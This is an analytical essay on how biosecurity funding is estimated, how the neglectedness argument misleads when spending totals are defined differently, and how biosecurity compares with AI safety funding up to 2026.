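The 4% is also weak because the author assigned all the money from funders aligned with effective altruism to GCBR priorities, and none of the money from anyone else. The figure is therefore just the effective altruist share of biosecurity philanthropy. Some vaccine research funded by Wellcome or Gates would be useful in an extreme pandemic, while some effective altruist grants might help mainly with ordinary outbreaks. The author's narrower claim is easier to accept, that work such as preventing bioterrorism, screening orders for synthetic DNA,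 and far-UVC (ultraviolet light that kills germs in occupied rooms) probably receives no more than 5% of the philanthropic total.

### Where the $130 billion comes from

The same post is the source of a widely quoted figure of $130 billion a year for all biosecurity spending worldwide by governments, companies and charities. This matches the author's figure for health philanthropy only by coincidence.

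The author started from $9.8 trillion a year of "public health" spending, of which governments paid $7.7 trillion. Those sums are about as large as all the world's health spending, including hospitals and doctors. To estimate the share for biosecurity, the author compared biosecurity budgets with health budgets in the United States and Britain, got an average of about 1.5%, and lowered it to 1% because other countries probably spend less.

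That 1% of $7.7 trillion would be $77 billion, but the post gives about $100 billion for governments, which implies a share of 1.3%. The post then multiplies this figure by 1.27, the ratio of total to government health spending, to reach about $130 billion.

| Share assumed | Governments, $ billions | World total, $ billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3% (implied by the published figures) | 100 | 127 |
| 1% (stated in the method) | 77 | 98 |
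| 0.5% | 39 | 49 |

Even 1% looks too high, because the US figure in the comparison relied on the misread five-year request. The author later replaced it with the Council on Strategic Risks' $24.3 billion, which cut the US figure by almost three-quarters. The author then called the $100 billion for governments "effectively an upper bound" and said the real amount could be half that or less, but left the $130 billion in the post's summary.

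The multiplication by 1.27 is also doubtful. It is right only if companies and households devote the same share of their health spending to biosecurity as governments do. The post offers no evidence for this, and private health spending includes things like dental appointments, which don't meaningfully contribute to pandemic preparedness.

The OECD's $230 billion for 2022 covers much more than the post's definition does, so it does not support the $130 billion estimate. Under the post's definition, $50 billion to $100 billion fits the author's own assumptions better, but the method is too crude to support even that range with much confidence.

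### Funding since 2022

The 2024 estimate mostly used data from after 2020, when funders were both joining and leaving the field. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder supported effective altruist causes, collapsed in November 2022. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, reported in its 2023 guide *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* that the loss of FTX-linked philanthropies and the departure of other funders had removed "millions of dollars" from biosecurity. That figure is imprecise, and losing a promised grant is different from losing an annual budget. The guide also describes fatigue with the subject of pandemics among policymakers and traditional foundations.

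Few people direct philanthropic spending in this field, and they tend to know one another's work. Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on catastrophic biological risks* recommended that donors support SecureBio, which was already an Open Philanthropy grantee, and IBBIS, an international biosecurity initiative. Andrew Snyder-Beattie of Open Philanthropy and Joshua Monrad of Effective Giving, another funder, reviewed the guide and gave feedback on the 2024 estimate.

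#### Coefficient Giving's expansion

Coefficient Giving expected to direct more than $100 million to biosecurity in 2026 and had passed $150 million by early September. Its reasons included the possibility that AI could make biological weapons easier to develop and the threat of mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of natural molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognize. That year it also called for proposals to prevent engineered biological threats and to improve the response if prevention fails. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes a plan built around protective equipment, safer buildings, detection systems that work for any pathogen, and rapid medical countermeasures.

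If every other funder had stayed at its level in the 2024 estimate, $150 million would raise the effective altruist share of biosecurity philanthropy from about 4% to about 13% and put Coefficient Giving ahead of Novo Nordisk. The 13% is only a rough guide, because other funders have certainly changed their budgets since then, and the $150 million is a commitment, part of which probably covers several years.

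Coefficient Giving also invests in for-profit biosecurity and AI companies. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), Coefficient Giving's default policy is to donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in companies affected by the policies it supports. It expects its investments in the two kinds of company together to total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027. The same dollar can easily be counted twice, first as an investment in a biosecurity company and then as a gift to a malaria charity.

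#### Money announced and money paid

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in the AI company OpenAI, could become another major funder. In the foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI*, OpenAI cofounder Wojciech Zaremba promised investment in defenses that do not depend on knowing the pathogen in advance, such as protective equipment and indoor air cleaning. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalizing more than $130 million in "AI resilience" grants. The grants also cover cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. Manifund found that the foundation had still not published a list of them by November 1, so the amount for biosecurity is unknown.

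Across all its programs, the foundation had announced $815 million by late September 2026 and paid out nearly $200 million, or about a quarter. Much of the rest is unrelated to outbreaks. For example, the $100 million in life sciences grants that Zaremba mentions is for diseases such as Alzheimer's.

The largest health foundations have made long-term pledges that are hard to convert into annual biosecurity figures. In May 2025 the Gates Foundation said it would spend $200 billion over the next 20 years and then close, but that sum covers all its work. Gates and Wellcome made more specific pledges to CEPI in 2022, which average $30 million a year each over five years, though the actual payments may not have been even.

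Philanthropic spending in October 2026 included $3.4 million from the Hewlett Foundation for research on whether AI models' scores on biology tests reflect what people can do with them in a real laboratory, according to the UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* (2026). The same month, the British government committed £100 million to a new AI biosecurity laboratory, and Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic would add up to £200 million in credits and access to their models. The companies' support does not belong in a total for philanthropy, because it comes from businesses and probably costs them less than its stated value.

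## The neglectedness argument and the comparison with AI safety funding

Effective altruists usually compare problems by their importance (how much good it would do to solve them), their tractability (how much progress extra effort would make) and their neglectedness (how few resources they already receive). Neglectedness matters because people tend to fund the best projects first, so an extra dollar should achieve more where others have spent little. This reasoning is hard to apply to biosecurity because the field looks well funded or almost ignored depending on which spending is counted.

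The three factors multiply together. Let G be the value of solving the whole problem and R the current yearly spending. Let T measure tractability, so that if 1% more spending would solve 0.01% of the problem, T is 0.01. An extra dollar raises spending by a proportion of 1/R, which solves T/R of the problem. Therefore:

value of an extra dollar ≈ G × T × 1/R

So far this is true by definition. It becomes an argument when people assume that T stays about the same at every level of spending. Under that assumption, which economists would call logarithmic returns, every doubling of spending solves an equal share of the problem, and the value of an extra dollar is proportional to 1/R.

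The 2024 estimate for all biosecurity spending worldwide is $130 billion, and the same author estimates philanthropic spending on the worst pandemics at $40 million. Using the second figure instead of the first as current spending makes an extra dollar appear 3,250 times as valuable, without any new information about pathogens or what the dollar would buy.

The assumption is also hard to defend over such a wide range. It implies that going from $40 million to $80 million would solve as much of the problem as going from $130 billion to $260 billion. Under the formula, the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as R approaches zero, although a field with very little money may be unable to pay for even one working laboratory.

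A narrower definition should change more than R. Using $40 million makes sense only if the rest of the $130 billion does nothing about the worst pandemics. If some of it helps, a fair count has to include that part:

| Share of the $130 billion that helps against the worst pandemics | Spending that counts | Value of an extra dollar, compared with counting all $130 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | $40 million | 3,250 times |
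| 0.1% | $170 million | 765 times |
| 1% | $1.34 billion | 97 times |
| 10% | $13 billion | 10 times |

Counting 1% of ordinary spending reduces the multiplier by 97%. The overlap therefore affects the multiplier far more than whether the philanthropic figure is $40 million or $60 million.

### The argument before COVID-19

GiveWell made an early version of the neglectedness argument when it compared nearly $6 billion of US federal spending in 2012 with philanthropic involvement that it called "quite limited". Because the government was so heavily involved, GiveWell thought a philanthropist would probably focus on advocacy rather than simply add money. The large federal budget then makes the field more attractive to donors, because a small grant might redirect a large sum.

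In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of biosecurity spending more directly. They assumed that a $250 billion program would cut the risk of human extinction from biological threats by 1% of its existing level. According to Gregory Lewis's 2020 profile for 80,000 Hours, their estimates ranged from $0.13 to $1,600 per year of healthy life saved, counting the future people who would never live if humanity died out. Lewis considered this better value than additional health spending in rich countries.

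The range is about 12,000-fold, wider than the 3,250-fold gap in the worked example. Most of it comes from different estimates of the starting risk. In Millett and Snyder-Beattie's models, the chance of extinction is between 0.00016% and 0.014% per century, while the median estimate in a 2008 survey at a conference on global catastrophes was 2% for engineered pandemics by 2100. The $0.13 figure corresponds to the survey estimate, which they described as probably "highly subjective and unreliable". The figures also imply that roughly ten quadrillion future years of life are at stake. The 1% reduction is an assumption, so the calculation shows what such a program would be worth if it worked, but not that anyone could build it.

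In *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk, the philosopher Toby Ord noted that the body responsible for the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty banning such weapons, had a yearly budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. That budget pays for a small secretariat and leaves out what governments spend on stopping the spread of biological weapons. The Pentagon requested $306 million for its Cooperative Biological Engagement program alone for FY2014. Using $1.4 million instead of $130 billion in the formula would make a dollar look about 93,000 times as valuable.

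Lewis's profile for 80,000 Hours has better evidence that the convention needed money, because it describes specific problems that more money would have fixed. The convention had about three staff, its 2017 meeting went ahead only because some states had overpaid, and its 2018 meeting ended a day early for lack of funds.

Lewis also argued that biosecurity as a whole could be neglected in absolute terms, even though it received far more than AI safety. By Lewis's count, the US spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, while AI safety received tens of millions of dollars a year. To support the case for more spending, Lewis cited a World Bank estimate of a 14% to 49% rate of return on pandemic preparedness, but considered it optimistic. Lewis's "quality-adjusted" total of about $1 billion for the worst biological risks at least counts broad spending at a discount, since most of the total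 came from work with other primary aims. Using this total would reduce the multiplier from 3,250 to 130.

The organization's later profile, *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, puts US biodefense spending in 2019 at $17 billion, more than five times Lewis's figure for the same year. Lewis had added up only the biosecurity and pandemic categories in the federal health security counts, leaving out broad preparedness. Under the 1/R rule, the estimated value of an extra dollar differs by the same factor.

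### The 2026 version

In its 2026 profile, 80,000 Hours cites the $130 billion world total but says that work on the most catastrophic pandemics "remained especially neglected". It also calls the resources for pandemic prevention "modest", noting that US biodefense spending had "only grown" by $10 billion since 2019. That is a rise of almost 60% before inflation, but whether the resources are modest depends on the size of the threat, not on how fast spending has grown.

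Estimates of the threat also vary. The profile favors those from a forecasting tournament, in which different groups' median estimates of the chance of human extinction from biological causes by 2100 ranged from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 100. This 500-fold range carries over directly to G, the importance term.

80,000 Hours ranks pandemics somewhat below AI, partly because it considers AI safety more neglected. It also says that biosecurity may be more tractable, because public health is an established field with known methods. Decades of spending built the laboratories and agencies that make progress easier, so a field that has them can hardly also score well on neglectedness.

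### Does ordinary health spending count?

Surveillance can detect both small and large outbreaks, and a hospital that copes well with influenza is better prepared for something worse. Lewis acknowledges this overlap in the 80,000 Hours profile and quotes Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who expected work on ordinary outbreaks and work on the worst biological risks to share hospitals, medicines, vaccines and most of their staff. Inglesby doubted that a lasting profession devoted solely to the worst risks would form.

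Lewis replies that the overlap is real but partial. Existing programs reflect conventional priorities, so someone who cares mainly about extreme pandemics should be able to pick better projects than the average government-funded one. Protective equipment is a plausible example, because a good respirator should work against almost any airborne pathogen, while vaccines stockpiled for known diseases might be useless against a pathogen designed to evade them.

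Lewis also says the case would be weaker if existing programs already aimed closely at catastrophic risk, because biosecurity would then resemble climate change, a huge problem that is less neglected. I don't think anyone has measured how much existing programs overlap with work on catastrophic risk well enough to rule this out. But the 3,250-fold multiplier is only right if there is no overlap, which is not believable.

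### What neglectedness adds once a funder knows the projects

By February 2024 Open Philanthropy had made about $191 million in biosecurity grants. That year it commissioned an estimate of how much others were spending, and a reader of the estimate asked why such an experienced funder still wanted to know. The reader argued that neglectedness helps a funder choose which fields to investigate, but that a funder with years of grants behind it should compare what the next grants would achieve.

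This seems right to me. Blueprint Biosecurity, a nonprofit that works on pandemic defenses, modeled the cost of stockpiling reusable respirators for essential workers worldwide, which 80,000 Hours reports as about $50 billion over 20 years. To judge that proposal, a funder needs to know how well the respirators work, whether people would wear them and whether governments would pay. Knowing whether the field currently gets $40 million or $130 billion doesn't answer any of these questions.

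A similar test can be applied to CEPI, the vaccine coalition, which spends about $300 million a year. The best global health charities save a life for roughly $5,000, so CEPI would match them by preventing an average of 60,000 deaths a year. If pandemics kill around 1.6 million people a year on a long-run average, that is about 4% of the toll. Whether CEPI achieves this is open to dispute and depends on how many deaths its vaccine work prevents.

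Funding totals can still help an experienced funder somewhat. The 2024 estimate found very little philanthropic funding from outside effective altruism for far-UVC light or DNA screening, and identified large health foundations that might support related work. But it cautions against relying on funding levels to judge which interventions have enough money, because projects that look alike can address very different threats.

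### A case that does not need neglectedness

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, argue for more spending using the cost-benefit methods that US agencies apply to road safety and pollution. They consider a ten-year American program against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, and put its cost below $400 billion. Their itemized costs come to about $320 billion:

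- $176.4 billion for the Biden administration's $88.2 billion biodefense request, repeated for a second five years
- $122.4 billion for a national system to find new pathogens in water and wastewater
- up to $10 billion each for nuclear risk and AI safety
- $0.8 billion for the Biological Weapons Convention, at the $80 million a year that Ord recommended

They assume the program would cut the chance of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points over the decade. This would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for ten years. About four-fifths of the benefit would go to Americans already alive, so the case does not depend on counting benefits to future generations.

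The result depends heavily on the assumed risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley illustrate but do not fully defend. On their other assumptions, the program breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.06 points. That is about 3% of the total risk, since the estimates they use, from Ord, imply a 1.85% chance of such a catastrophe per decade. If the true risk were a tenth as high, the program would have to remove about a third of it to break even.

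In a footnote, Shulman and Thornley make a less speculative case for the pandemic measures alone. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance of one from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, only slightly more than the roughly $30 billion the measures would cost. To break even, the measures would have to reduce the risk by about 19%, which Shulman and Thornley think is easily achievable. The World Bank assumed a 20% reduction from a much cheaper program, but in a profile for 80,000 Hours, Lewis called that plausibly too optimistic and calculated that a 10% reduction would only just cover the program's costs.

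Shulman and Thornley also advise against using governments' thresholds for ordinary health care to judge cost-effectiveness estimates that count future generations. Their advice would rule out presenting Millett and Snyder-Beattie's figures to governments with Lewis's comparison to health spending.

Current spending still matters in a cost-benefit analysis because it affects how much the next program is estimated to add. But a government that spends billions may still be spending too little.

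### AI safety funding, year by year

AI safety here means work to reduce severe risks from AI, including research on controlling AI systems and work on rules for their use. Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million to it in 2023. The $40 million for the worst pandemics covers every funder aligned with effective altruism, so a closer comparison is Open Philanthropy's own biosecurity giving, which was $30 million in the 2024 estimate. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype cofounder Jaan Tallinn finances, gave another $33 million across all its causes in 2023, mostly for AI.

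AI safety funding then grew faster than biosecurity funding. The funders in Manifund's November 2026 bulletin gave about $566 million to AI safety in 2025 and expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025, $ millions | Expected in 2026, $ millions |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
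| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

Both totals include money for other things. Coefficient Giving's $409 million for 2025 includes $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general, and the organization reports $351 million for technical AI safety, security and building the field. Using the $351 million figure brings the 2025 total to about $508 million. Including Astralis, a European foundation, would raise that total. It deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months but has not published a figure for 2025.

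The 2026 total is less certain. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks in general, and presumably includes the $150 million or more that it had committed to biosecurity by early September. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is Manifund's guess, based on at least $130 million of grants that the foundation was finalizing in June, some of them for biosecurity. Subtracting the $150 million and replacing the $250 million with $130 million leaves just under $1.6 billion. Longview, which advises wealthy donors, has removed the page that gave its $200 million target. Much of the money also covers several years, including a two-year grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory.

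Manifund's list counts some money twice. In 2025, for example, Coefficient Giving awarded $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organization that now makes its own grants and has a separate row in the list. Manifund thinks this double counting does not change the overall picture, which is probably true because a few large donors provide so much of the total.

Of the $34.2 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in grants in 2025, about $29.4 million (86%) went to AI and $2.6 million (7%) to biosecurity. Some grantees work on both, so the AI share could be anywhere from 82% to 89%.

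#### Governments and AI companies

There is no official worldwide total for government spending on AI safety. In 2023, the British government put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. The institute's Alignment Project, which funds outside research, has more than £27 million. Not all of that is public money, since Manifund lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several philanthropies among the project's backers. In the United States, Shulman and Thornley note $20 million in National Science Foundation grants for AI safety research. A newer federal program for university research, AI Forge, offers awards of about $1.5 million each.

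AI companies generally do not report their safety spending separately, and it would be hard to define because some work, such as training a model to follow instructions, makes the model both safer and a better product. Their outside commitments are easier to find. Manifund lists computing power that Nvidia values at $250 million over five years for British research, $5 million from the data company Mercor, and an industry fund that began in 2023 with more than $10 million and now seems to be winding down. Anyone who includes the companies' internal work in the AI total should also include vaccine makers' research in the biosecurity total.

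### Which field has less money?

| Money counted | Biosecurity | AI safety | Field with less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy for catastrophic risks, around 2023 | $40 million | $46 million from Open Philanthropy alone | Biosecurity, narrowly |
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | $65 million | $351 million | Biosecurity |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | $2.6 million | $29.4 million | Biosecurity |
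| All philanthropy, 2025 | about $1 billion (2024 estimate) | about $500 million | AI safety |
| All philanthropy, 2026 (expected) | about $1.1 billion | $1.6 billion to $1.85 billion | Biosecurity |
| Government | $12.06 billion (US, enacted for FY2022) | No total; known programs are far smaller | AI safety, by a wide margin |

The $1.1 billion estimate for 2026 assumes that every biosecurity funder except Coefficient Giving is spending the same amount as in the 2024 estimate. The comparison of government spending is crude but hard to overturn, because even if governments worldwide were spending $1 billion a year on AI safety, the US government alone would be spending twelve times as much on biodefense.

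80,000 Hours is therefore right that AI safety is more neglected if all government money counts. But donors who care mainly about catastrophic risks now give much less to biosecurity than to AI safety. For them, the choice of row depends on how much government biodefense spending helps against the worst pandemics. Counting only philanthropy for AI safety, the two fields would have had equal funding in 2025 if about 3.5% of that $12.06 billion helped. By 2026 the share needed had risen to about 12%, and counting government and company money for AI safety would raise it further. If Lewis's old guess of $1 billion still held, biosecurity would have had more money than AI safety philanthropy in 2025 and less in 2026.
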